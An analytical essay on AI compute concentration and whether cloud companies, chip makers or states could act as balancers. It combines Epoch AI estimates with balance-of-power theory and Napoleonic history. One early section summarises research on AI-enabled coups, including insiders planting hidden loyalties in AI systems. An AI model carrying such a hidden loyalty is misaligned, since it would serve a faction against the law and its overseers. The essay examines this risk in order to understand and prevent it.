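# Third parties that counter the concentration of AI compute and capability

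## What a balancing third party is, and who holds AI compute now

Building and running the most capable AI systems takes specialised chips, data centres and electricity, which the industry together calls compute. A few American companies own most of the world's supply, and two AI developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), rent a fast-growing part of it. If the trend continues, very few organisations could control most compute and, with it, the most capable AI. Chip makers, cloud companies, rival laboratories, governments and public bodies could all counter this by strengthening those behind, restraining the leader or spreading capability more widely. Scholars of international politics call an outsider in this position a balancer.

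A balancer is a third party that shifts its support or resources to stop any one actor from dominating the others. For example, a cloud company with spare chips could balance between two AI developers by renting chips to the one that is behind or refusing more capacity to the leader. It would change sides if the follower pulled ahead. A rival would keep the chips to train its own model, because it wants to win. A regulator applies rules to both developers regardless of which is ahead. A mediator tries to settle a dispute between them without strengthening either, and a neutral party stays out. Renting to the leader because it seems likely to win is called bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing.

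Real companies mix these roles. Google trains frontier models at Google DeepMind and also rents chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Hardly any company or government describes itself as a balancer of AI. Sometimes an actor declares that aim, sometimes commentators attribute it to them, and often compute spreads more evenly just because a firm sells to whoever pays. The effect on the follower may be the same in each case, but the follower has less reason to expect help next year if that help is a side effect of profit-seeking. A balancer also needs to be pivotal, meaning that its choice of side decides which side prevails.

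### Why concentration could be dangerous even with obedient AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the danger that people could use obedient AI systems to seize a state, whereas much of the writing on AI risk concerns systems that escape their owners' control. Anyone who has tried to seize a state has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and those people can refuse, leak or desert. AI systems able to do their work would remove that check, and systems that obeyed more reliably would remove it more completely.

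The three authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of government or of a company could make an AI workforce loyal to himself instead of to the law. Insiders could plant a hidden loyalty in systems that an army or a ministry later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy or hacking. A balancer mainly helps against exclusive access, because a group loses its decisive advantage when independent parties have comparable systems. Spreading chips more widely does little about personal or hidden loyalties. For those, the authors propose rules on what AI may do and audits of the systems.

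In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that compute at the leading laboratories grows four to five times a year, while the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. By his estimate, the number of AI workers a laboratory could run therefore rises about tenfold a year. If OpenAI had 10 million such workers in 2026, an illustrative figure, it would have more of them than there are people on Earth by about the end of the decade. Patel also thinks today's models are far from able to take over a whole white-collar job, so the argument about coups concerns systems that do not exist yet.

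### Owners, users and governments

One company often owns a chip while another runs models on it, and a government has legal power over the chip. For example, an American cloud company might own chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent them to a Chinese laboratory. The owner can decline to renew the lease, the laboratory decides what to train, and a government can forbid the sale of chips or the construction of a data centre.

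The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a fleet's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. Chips with the same rating can perform differently in practice. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-centre companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and their share had fallen. The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but is unlikely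 to supply the millions of chips needed to close the gap.

These estimates are based on limited disclosure. Nvidia says only that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to divide that half among them.

OpenAI and Anthropic barely register as owners, because their cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out. Counting by use gives them a much larger place. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI compute at about 10 to 15% at the end of 2025, and described the estimate as tentative. Newer figures for the same date followed in September, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

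| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

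The last column divides each laboratory's median by 16 million H100-equivalents, the number running in Epoch's reference case. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then. The five medians add up to about 38% of the running total. If installation is slower and only 12 million are running, which Epoch also considers, the same five laboratories' share is 51%. Epoch's judgement in May that they "probably" used less than half therefore depends on how quickly cloud companies install their chips.

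The estimates have other weaknesses. Google and Meta do not publish how they split their chips between AI laboratories and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor and so not an ideal source, wrote for its investors. Epoch also counts the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their own customers in Anthropic's total, but leaves the equivalent chips at Microsoft out of OpenAI's, which they could raise by up to a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only American developers.

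AI compute is most concentrated when measured by jurisdiction. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and that the share is growing. This estimate includes all chips in the country, whoever owns them, while the 71% above is the share held by five American companies worldwide. Because those companies often build abroad and American law also applies to their headquarters, the US government probably has legal power over a larger share of compute than either figure shows.

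Which third parties could act as a balance depends on whether compute is measured by ownership, use or jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute from a handful of owners, who could in principle cut either of them off. Measured by use, the two are among five large laboratories. Nearly all the owners and renters are under United States jurisdiction, and other states have little compute of their own to act as a counterweight.

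Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Dylan Patel, the podcast's guest, says that leading Chinese laboratories other than ByteDance's have 100 to 200 megawatts of computing capacity each (the industry measures data centres by the power they draw). He expects Anthropic to have more than 5,000 megawatts by the end of 2026. Yet the Chinese laboratories' models do not seem far behind, at least among those released publicly. Patel says the main training run for Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Laboratories use most of their remaining compute for experiments and for serving customers. He expects the difference in compute to matter more once AI does much of the research.

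### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. Unlike Epoch, he does not publish the data and code behind his forecasts. In August 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and 40 to 50% in 2027. If that continued, the two would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

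The last step can be checked against his own figures. The two laboratories began 2026 with about 4 gigawatts between them, and he expects each to exceed 5 by December. He projects that the world will add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to more than 200. If the two took 70 to 80% of new capacity in 2028, a case he discusses, they would have roughly 80 to 95 gigawatts, still less than half of the world total. His claim that they would have "most" therefore also depends on new chips doing three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, and on the laboratories' fleets being newer than average. If the two took only half of the 2028 additions, they would have about 70 gigawatts, or around a third of the total.

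Patel acknowledges that price is one obstacle to the laboratories buying 70% of compute. Compute mostly costs $10 million to $15 million a megawatt, and he thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt to buy that much. They can outbid others today because they earn more from each megawatt, but he does not know whether Google, Meta or Amazon would sell so much at any price.

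Their earning power depends on releasing their best models, and both have held models back over safety concerns. While those models stay unreleased, competitors look better and the two have less money to bid with. Regulation could also constrain them, through limits on releases or local bans on data centres. He describes a combined 100 gigawatts by 2028 as "a very aggressive goal".

Epoch made a cruder projection in May. If OpenAI and Anthropic had a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch estimated that the two actually held 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. At the same growth rates, that share would reach 36 to 47% by the end of 2028, a little short of Patel's forecast.

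Small changes in the growth rates change the answer a lot, though. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace the two laboratories would reach only 27 to 36% of it. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch's Josh You, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total slowed to that rate and the laboratories kept quadrupling theirs, they would have between 60 and 80%. With a range this wide, 2028 is only a plausible date for two companies to pass half of the world's total.

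According to the newest evidence, Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $8.95 billion in the first half of the year. The first-half figure comes from its IPO filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

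The filing does not disclose gigawatts, and dollars are an unreliable substitute because compute prices change. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis data in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A buyer who paid the full increase would get only two and a half times as much compute for four times the money. Anthropic links its results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so it probably avoided much of the increase.

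Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's chip contracts at roughly $800 billion in total, and estimates that the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, though costs this large might seem to limit concentration.

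### What pushes towards concentration

Both Patels think the pressure comes from the technology as much as from the companies. Training has large economies of scale because teaching a model a skill costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the developer with the most users has the lowest cost per user. If models begin to learn from the work they do for customers, the most widely used model will also learn the most. And if AI speeds up AI research, the laboratory with the best model has the best help in building the next one. The industry's term for the extreme form of this is "recursive self-improvement."

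Economies of scale are already at work, while the podcast's summary places learning from deployment and self-improvement in the future. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to serve customers, and most of the rest for training, research and its own use of Claude. This is some early evidence of where the laboratories expect to find their returns. Dylan Patel expects the customer share to keep falling, because a chip that improves the next model may be worth more to a laboratory than one that serves customers. He can imagine a laboratory whose best internal model is six months ahead of anything the public can use, which is close to the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

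His one comfort is that customers still gain more from the models than the laboratories do. But he calls this his "cope", because a laboratory that earns more by using its chips itself has no reason to keep selling to them. He can name only two things that could prevent concentration, slower progress and heavy regulation. The closest thing to a third force in his account is SpaceX and Meta, which build data centres before they have a customer and can decide later whether to use the chips themselves or sell the capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic.

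## How a smaller party can decide the balance between larger ones

A company with spare data centres can matter more than its size suggests if the developers bidding for them are closely matched. Political writers noticed the same thing about states long ago. In *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), the Scottish philosopher David Hume traced the practice of supporting the weaker side back to ancient Greece, where the Athenians "always threw themselves into the lighter scale". Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won the battle of Leuctra in 371 BC, and then sided with the defeated Spartans. The Athenians said they did this out of generosity, but Hume thought they were jealous of the winner.

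In his account, Persia was militarily weak compared with the Greek republics and protected itself by helping whichever side was losing. He credits this policy with prolonging the empire by nearly a century. The Persians neglected it once, when Philip of Macedon began his rise, and the empire soon fell.

Hume's best example is Hiero, king of Syracuse, who was allied with Rome but sent aid to Carthage when a revolt by its mercenaries threatened to destroy it. The Greek historian Polybius, whom Hume quotes, explained that if Carthage fell, nobody could stop Rome from doing as it liked. A cloud company would be doing much the same if it earned most of its money from the leading AI developer but made sure the follower also had chips.

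In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern study of international politics, called a party in this role the "holder of the balance". It has no permanent friends or enemies. It stays apart while the two sides are equally strong and joins the weaker side when they are not. Because both sides need it, it can set conditions for joining a war and for supporting the peace afterwards. Morgenthau added that it can also use this position to pursue its own aims. This fits badly with the rest of his description, since a holder that benefits from being needed has a reason to keep the two sides competing for its support as well as a reason to keep them equal.

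### Whether a balance needs a balancer

Morgenthau's holder does the balancing on everyone's behalf. In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), the political scientist Morton Kaplan gave the job to every major state at once. His "balance of power" system has a handful of states of roughly equal strength, all following six rules, which in plain words are:

1. Build up your own strength, but negotiate before you fight.
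2. Fight before you pass up a chance to gain strength.
3. Stop fighting before you eliminate a major state.
4. Oppose any state or coalition that starts to dominate the rest.
5. Restrain anyone who wants to put an authority above the states.
6. Let a defeated major state back in as an acceptable partner, or bring a minor state up to replace it.

Rule 4, the balancing rule, works only while enough partners remain to form an opposing coalition. Rules 3 and 6 preserve those partners. If the leading AI developer bought the follower, or the follower went bankrupt, a cloud company that wanted to balance against the leader would have no rival to rent computing power to.

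In *Theoretical systems and political realities*, his 1958 review of Kaplan's book, the economist Kenneth Boulding objected that Kaplan had not explained how states come to accept the rules. Boulding excused this in a first attempt at a theory, but the omission is harder to excuse when the theory is applied to companies. A laboratory that spared a failing rival because it might need a partner later would struggle to justify that to its investors, and an agreement among rivals to hold back the leader might be illegal under competition law.

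Kaplan (1961) wrote in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* that the model's claims about alliances concern the type of alignment and do not identify which states will ally. The claims also hold only under the conditions that the model specifies. So even if AI companies met those conditions, the model would give a reason to expect some opposition to a dominant laboratory, but no reason to expect it from any particular party, such as Google or Amazon.

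Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a balance does not need a balancer. Balances tend to form wherever states want to survive and have no higher authority to protect them, even if nobody intends the result. A threatened state can build up its own strength (internal balancing) or look for allies (external balancing). Two superpowers can balance each other by internal effort alone, as the United States and the Soviet Union mostly did. In AI, a follower that raises money and builds its own data centres is balancing internally, and if that is enough, it does not need a third party.

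Waltz regarded the balancer as a generalisation from British history. He thought Britain could play the part only if the stronger side's margin was small enough for Britain to make up the difference, and only if Britain wanted little for itself on the continent. A state with territory to gain there would have had a reason to prefer one side. Both conditions apply to a cloud company choosing between AI developers, and the second is hard to meet for a company that owns shares in one of them.

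Rome is a difficult case for the idea that balances of power form by themselves. Hume points out that it never faced the general coalition its conquests should have provoked. Few other states were alarmed when Hannibal invaded Italy, even though the war would decide who ruled the Mediterranean. Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral until Hannibal was winning and then joined him, an example of bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger party. The kings Massinissa, Attalus and Prusias helped Rome for their own reasons and, Hume says, never seem to have suspected "that they were forging their own chains". He thought a simple treaty between Massinissa and Carthage would have kept the Romans out of Africa.

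Waltz claimed only a tendency, so one failure does not refute him. But a tendency is little comfort when a single failure can be permanent, as it was for Rome's neighbours.

Boulding gave a reason why balances might stop forming. He thought the main thing missing from Kaplan's book was an account of how large a state can usefully become. If large organisations work badly, many states of moderate size survive. As communication improves, states can usefully grow larger, and bigger states absorb smaller ones until two remain and finally one. He compared this to a market that passes from competition to duopoly and then monopoly. Economies of scale in training AI models also favour concentration. A balancer can even up the compute of two developers for a while, but the one with more users will tend to pull ahead again.

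### What the third party gains

In *Soziologie* (1908), the German sociologist Georg Simmel distinguished the mediator from the *tertius gaudens* ("the third who rejoices"), who profits from a quarrel between two others. The two may compete for the third party's support, or be so busy with each other that it can do as it pleases. Simmel saw that the third party can be weak compared with either of them, as long as it is strong enough to cover the gap between them. This is why small parties in a parliament often have influence far beyond their size. The advantage disappears if the two larger parties reach an agreement.

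A cloud company can profit in this way without intending to balance anything. When two developers bid against each other for its chips, the price rises and the company sells to the higher bidder. That will often be the leader, because a laboratory with better models tends to earn more from each chip. If price alone decided the sale, the third party's compute would therefore tend to go to the developer that is already ahead.

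In *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956), Theodore Caplow tried to predict which side the third party would take. He assumed that a stronger party can control a weaker one and will try to, that each party wants to control as many of the others as it can, and that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Suppose a leader has 45 units of strength, a follower 35 and a third party 20.

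The leader would accept either partner, because it would dominate its partner and the pair would dominate the party left out. The follower would prefer to ally with the third party, because it would be the senior partner and the pair would outweigh the leader. In an alliance with the leader, the follower would be the junior partner and would control only the third party, which it could already control alone. The third party has no preference, because it would be the junior partner and on the winning side in either alliance.

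Caplow therefore predicted that the smallest party would ally with either the leader or the follower, and that those two would not ally with each other. The smallest party is always on the winning side, but it isn't necessarily a balancer, because in his theory it would join the leader as readily as the follower.

Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the idea in *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957). Groups of three students played a board game in which each player moved by the throw of a die multiplied by a fixed weight. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the strongest player was sure to win unless the other two combined. The two weakest players formed the most common pair, and they did so more often than Caplow's theory predicts. One plausible reason is that the weakest player expected a fairer split of the prize from a partner nearer its own strength. Unlike the players, real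 companies often have existing contracts or shareholdings that tie them to the strongest.

### Why 20% can count for as much as 45%

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) gives a more exact form of Caplow's arithmetic by measuring how often each voter's support is decisive. Voters join a coalition one at a time, and the voter who brings the total past the winning threshold is pivotal. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that voter is pivotal.

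With shares of 45, 35 and 20 and a majority needed to win, there are six orderings:

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal party |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, follower, balancer | 45, **80**, 100 | Follower |
| Leader, balancer, follower | 45, **65**, 100 | Balancer |
| Follower, leader, balancer | 35, **80**, 100 | Leader |
| Follower, balancer, leader | 35, **55**, 100 | Balancer |
| Balancer, leader, follower | 20, **65**, 100 | Leader |
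| Balancer, follower, leader | 20, **55**, 100 | Follower |

Each party is pivotal in two of the six, so each has an index of one third. The leader has more than twice the balancer's share but no more power, because any two of the three can win and none can win alone. Any other split that meets this condition, such as 49, 48 and 3, gives the same result.

The index changes abruptly once one party passes half. With shares of 51, 30 and 19, the leader is pivotal in every ordering, so its index is 1 and the others' is 0. The balancer's index has fallen from a third to 0, although its share has fallen by only one point.

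Shapley and Shubik wrote about committees, where votes stay fixed and rules define what counts as winning. Compute has no such rule, so half of the total is only a stand-in here for whatever lead would let one developer dominate the others. Nobody knows how large that lead would have to be.

### How long a balancer stays pivotal

Compute also grows, and at different rates for different owners. The balancer matters only while the follower and balancer together have more than the leader. Suppose that the leader's stock triples every year while the other two double theirs. After *t* years the leader has 45 × 3ᵗ and the other two have 55 × 2ᵗ. The two sides are equal when

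(3/2)ᵗ = 55/45, so *t* = ln(55/45) / ln(1.5) ≈ 0.49.

The balancer can decide the balance between the larger parties for only about half a year. By then it owns roughly 41% more compute than it started with, but its choice of side no longer decides the balance.

These numbers are illustrative, and the time the balancer has depends heavily on them. If the leader starts at 40 and the other two have 60 between them, the balancer has a year. With the original shares, the balancer has a little over eight months if the leader quadruples its compute each year while the others triple theirs.

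To stay pivotal for longer, the balancer has to change the growth rates. Transferring chips to the follower does not extend the deadline, because their combined total stays at 55. A chip supplier could change the growth rates by giving the follower a larger share of each year's production. A cloud company could do so by refusing to build the leader's next data centre, if nobody else built it instead.

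The calculation also leaves out the difficulty of combining two companies' compute, which can't be added together as easily as two parties' votes. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data over very fast connections, and chips in distant buildings do this less well. Software written for one type of chip may need rewriting for another. A follower might also hesitate to run its most valuable model on a competitor's machines. If these difficulties wasted half of the balancer's 20 units, the follower would have an effective 45, level with the leader, and the balancer would have no margin even on the first day.

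The opposite error is also possible. The Chinese laboratories' models suggest that a follower may not need as much compute as the leader. Suppose that half of the leader's compute is enough to build a comparable model. At the same growth rates, the follower could then keep up alone for about 13 months. For roughly another 13 months it would also need some of the balancer's compute, a little at first and all of it by the end. After that, even their combined compute would be too little. The balancer would therefore become important only after a year, when an observer might already have concluded that the follower was safe.

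### What a balancer needs

A balancer first has to notice the shift in time. Epoch AI published its December 2025 estimates for each laboratory in September 2026, so a balancer relying on them would have learned about the shift nine months late, after the half-year in the example had run out. Chip suppliers and cloud companies know their own orders and leases much sooner, but each sees only its own part of the market. Capability is even harder to observe if the leader doesn't release its best model. Early warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. Hume notes that Agelaus of Naupactus told a congress of Greek states what was at stake in the war between Rome and Hannibal.

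The smaller party also needs compute that it can reallocate. A company may own millions of chips but be able to redirect very few, because customers hold multi-year leases on them or its own products depend on them. The effect of redirecting chips also depends on who was using them before. In the example, renting 10 idle units to the follower brings it level with the leader, at 45 each. If the leader had been renting those 10 units as part of its 45, moving them to the follower would leave the leader with 35 and the follower with 45. This changes the difference between them by 20 units instead of 10, but it probably requires waiting for a lease to end or breaking it.

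The balance can shift faster than anyone can add computing capacity. If a balancer waits until the leader pulls away and then orders chips with Anthropic's lead time of 12 to 18 months, the chips will arrive long after a half-year window to respond has closed. The balancer would need capacity already running, or an option to take back capacity from a customer at short notice. Keeping chips idle for this purpose is expensive, and a commercial company would need a reason to bear the cost.

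Finally, a balancer must be free to change sides. Hume complained that Britain opposed France so openly that its allies "always reckon upon our force as upon their own" and refused reasonable peace terms. A cloud company that promised all its spare chips to the follower would still restrain the leader, since the pair would have 55 units against 45. But the company would lose its influence over the follower, which would no longer have to offer anything in return, and it could do little if the follower later became the leader. Shares in one developer and exclusive contracts reduce this freedom, as do export controls, which the company does not set.

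A balancer's freedom to change sides also makes it hard to rely on, because it could join the leader if the leader offered better terms. A follower deciding whether to borrow billions for a training run wants a promise of chips for several years, but a longer promise leaves the balancer less free to change sides.

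## States that have acted as balancers

Britain is the usual example of a balancer. From the late seventeenth century until the Second World War, it generally opposed whichever power seemed about to dominate the European mainland, first France and later Germany. Its methods followed from its small army, its large navy and its government's ability to borrow cheaply.

Britain mostly paid other countries to fight. In a treaty of 1805, it offered its allies £1.25 million a year for every 100,000 soldiers they fielded against Napoleon, or £12.50 a soldier, which covered only part of what a soldier cost. The British navy blockaded enemy ports to cut off overseas trade and protected Britain from invasion. Britain usually sent its own troops late, in small numbers and to places its ships could reach. Only about a third of the Duke of Wellington's army at Waterloo in 1815 was British.

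A cloud company that rented chips cheaply to the second-placed AI developer would be subsidizing it, much as Britain subsidized its allies. Britain's main worry was that an ally might take the money and then make its own deal with the enemy, and the company would have the same worry about the developer.

### The coalition that defeated Napoleon

France defeated or outlasted five coalitions between 1792 and 1809. Britain helped pay for most of them, but Napoleon could usually beat one member before the next was ready. In December 1805 he defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz while Prussia was still hesitating. He then offered Prussia Hanover, a German territory that belonged to the British king, and Prussia took it. When Prussia went to war with France in 1806, Austria stayed out and the Russians arrived too late to save the Prussian army.

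The sixth coalition formed after Napoleon's failed invasion of Russia. He invaded in June 1812 with roughly 600,000 men, including troops from Austria and Prussia, which had both sided with him after he defeated them. Most of that army never came back. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, and Britain began paying for allied troops. In March it promised Sweden £1 million for 30,000 men, and in June it promised Russia and Prussia about £2 million for 240,000 men between them.

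Austria did not immediately join the allies against Napoleon. During a truce in the summer of 1813, its foreign minister, Metternich, offered Napoleon a peace that would have left France with Belgium, the Rhineland and much of Italy. Napoleon refused, and Austria declared war on 12 August. Two months later, more than 300,000 allied troops defeated about 200,000 of Napoleon's at Leipzig. Bavaria had joined the allies the week before, and Saxon troops changed sides during the battle.

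Success nearly broke up the coalition, because its members disagreed about how far to advance and whether to leave Napoleon on the throne. In March 1814, at Chaumont in eastern France, the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, got Austria, Prussia and Russia to promise 150,000 men each and agree not to make a separate peace. Britain made the same commitments and added £5 million for the year. Allied troops entered Paris on 31 March.

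Austria, more than Britain, was the pivotal party in 1813 because it could still have joined either side. Nobody expected Britain to join Napoleon, so it had nothing to gain by threatening to. Britain's influence came from the subsidies its allies needed to keep their armies in the field.

Britain did change sides after Napoleon abdicated. In January 1815, less than a year after Paris fell, it signed a secret treaty with Austria and the defeated French against Russia and Prussia. Britain had funded both in the war against Napoleon, but they now wanted most of Poland and all of Saxony. Britain could ally with France only because the victors had left it intact as a major state, much as Kaplan's sixth rule recommends.

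### Why other states tolerated British sea power

Britain opposed dominance on land but used force to keep its own dominance at sea, so it was never neutral. In 1800 Russia, Denmark, Sweden and Prussia formed a league to protect their merchant ships from British searches. According to the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), the members planned to escort convoys together and keep 10 to 15 large warships in the North Sea. Britain attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in April 1801, and the league collapsed soon afterwards. In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen, although Denmark was neutral, and took its fleet to keep it from Napoleon.

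Eyre Crowe's *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907), an internal paper by a British Foreign Office official, tries to explain how Britain avoided a general coalition against it. Britain was an island with colonies all over the world, and Crowe wrote that its survival was "inseparably bound up with the possession of preponderant sea power". But a navy can reach any coast, so a state that rules the sea is in effect everybody's neighbour. Other states would naturally fear Britain and might combine against it, and Britain could not survive that for long.

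Crowe thought that Britain could prevent such a combination only by making its policy fit what most other countries wanted, which was independence first and free trade second. Britain therefore had to oppose any state that threatened the independence of others, and it had to keep its markets open. In this account, other countries would accept Britain's dominance at sea only if it acted as a balancer on land.

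The argument is partly self-serving. Crowe was arguing for firmness towards Germany, whose behaviour he compared to that of "a professional blackmailer", as the introduction to the memorandum at Classics of Strategy notes. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the Foreign Office, replied that to foreigners the British Empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe, screaming whenever anyone came near. Britain's respect for national independence also did not extend to India or Egypt, which it ruled.

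Crowe's prediction can still be tested. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared the European system with the global maritime system over five centuries to see whether coalitions became more common and larger as one state's share of power grew. In Europe, states often formed coalitions against a would-be dominant power. They did this far less often at sea, where opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller as naval power became more concentrated. Great powers were also more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it.

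Levy and Thompson's explanation resembles Crowe's. An army can invade a country, depose its government and stay, whereas a navy mostly protects trade, and a state that dominates trade rarely needs to govern other great powers. Its rivals may resent its terms of trade, but they fear invasion more. The leading sea power is also usually the leading economy, and it often provides shared benefits such as safe shipping routes. Allying with it can bring money, military help against a neighbour, or a share of the gains from a war it seems likely to win.

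There were exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain, and Britain lost the thirteen colonies. The absence of a coalition at other times does not prove that states consented to British dominance. Warships were expensive and took years to build, and after Britain seized the Danish fleet in 1807, every small naval power knew it could lose its own. Some states may have accepted British dominance because they saw no way to end it.

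### Neutral states and a distant balancer

Unlike Britain, Switzerland and Belgium could not act as balancers, even though both lay between rivals, because their obligation to stay neutral prevented them from joining the weaker side. The great powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815. In 1839 they guaranteed Belgium's in a treaty that required it to stay neutral towards all other states.

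Belgium's territory still mattered to the balance of power. Britain did not want a great power to hold the ports across the Channel, and Belgian neutrality kept them out of French and German hands. When Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914, Britain went to war. Swiss neutrality lasted, but it did not affect both sides equally. During the Second World War, Switzerland bought large amounts of gold from Germany's central bank, which gave Germany currency to spend abroad. A small country that hosts data centres for whichever AI developer pays most would likewise be neutral but help some developers more than others.

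The United States later took on a role similar to Britain's. From March 1941 it supplied Germany's enemies under the Lend-Lease programme, and it entered the war that December, after Japan attacked it. In 1945 no western European state could match the Soviet Union, so American troops remained in Europe. Political scientists use the term "offshore balancing" for leaving local states to contain a rising power in their region and stepping in only if they cannot.

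Americans still argue about whether to return to offshore balancing. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours fewer military commitments, contends that American dominance discourages allies from paying for their own defence and unites the United States' adversaries. The Cato Institute (2025) similarly argues that Europe can defend itself and matters less to the United States than it once did. The countries now in the European Union produce 14% of world output, compared with about a third in 1960. The National Interest's *Why Offshore Balancing Won't Work* counters that leaderless coalitions rarely last and that the sea has had a single naval guardian for most of the past five centuries.

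The two sides disagree about what local states would do if the United States stepped back. An AI balancer would face the same uncertainty. If it supplied the follower with cheap chips every year, the follower might build fewer data centres of its own. If it stopped, the follower might build more or give up.

### How often threatened states balance

Historians and political scientists have found that balancing is much less regular than Britain's record suggests. Levy and Thompson's *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005) examined when European great powers allied against the strongest state on the continent. According to their summary in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), great powers systematically balanced against the leading land power only when it was close to dominating Europe.

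This suggests that a state can build a considerable lead before others combine against it. It also means the finding depends on few episodes. The standard list of bids to dominate Europe has only six: Charles V, Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in each world war. The German historian Ludwig Dehio thought they all failed because powers from the edge of Europe or beyond it kept bringing in new resources. If he was right, the continental states could not have defeated these bids alone, which counts against Waltz's view that a balance needs no balancer.

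The historian Paul Schroeder made a broader objection in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994). He examined three centuries of European diplomacy and found that threatened states often did not balance. Some tried to hide, for example by declaring neutrality or ignoring the danger. Others joined the stronger side for protection or a share of the gains, and still others appealed to law and institutions. During a crisis in Germany in 1785, several of the smallest states turned to international law and tried to form their own union because they could not stop Austria or Prussia by force.

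Schroeder disputes even the cases that supporters of balancing cite most often. He argues that most states did not balance against France between 1600 and 1713. The Dutch negotiated with France in the hope of gaining part of the Spanish Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium. William III, often remembered as the organiser of resistance to Louis XIV, made a deal with him to divide the Spanish king's inheritance. In Schroeder's account, England then entered the war over that inheritance more for colonial and commercial gains than to restrain France.

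The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman defended realism in *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995), an exchange of letters with Schroeder. Realists explain what states do mainly by the power of other states and the lack of any authority above them. The Elmans said Schroeder had treated one realist theory, Waltz's, as if it were the whole school. Realists assume that states look after themselves and respond sensibly to outside threats. A small state that hides from a large one fits this assumption, as does a state that joins the winner to get territory. Some realists, such as Robert Gilpin, expect long periods in which one state dominates and nobody challenges it, because a challenge would probably fail.

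This defence of realism is reasonable, but it is not much help to someone hoping for a balancer. The Elmans accepted that Schroeder had shown that "in the aggregate, states do not balance", and called this an important finding. If hiding, joining the winner and resisting are all sensible responses to a dominant power, we can use the theory to explain any of them afterwards but not to predict whether help will come. A cloud company that signs a long lease with the leading AI developer may be acting as sensibly as one that refuses.

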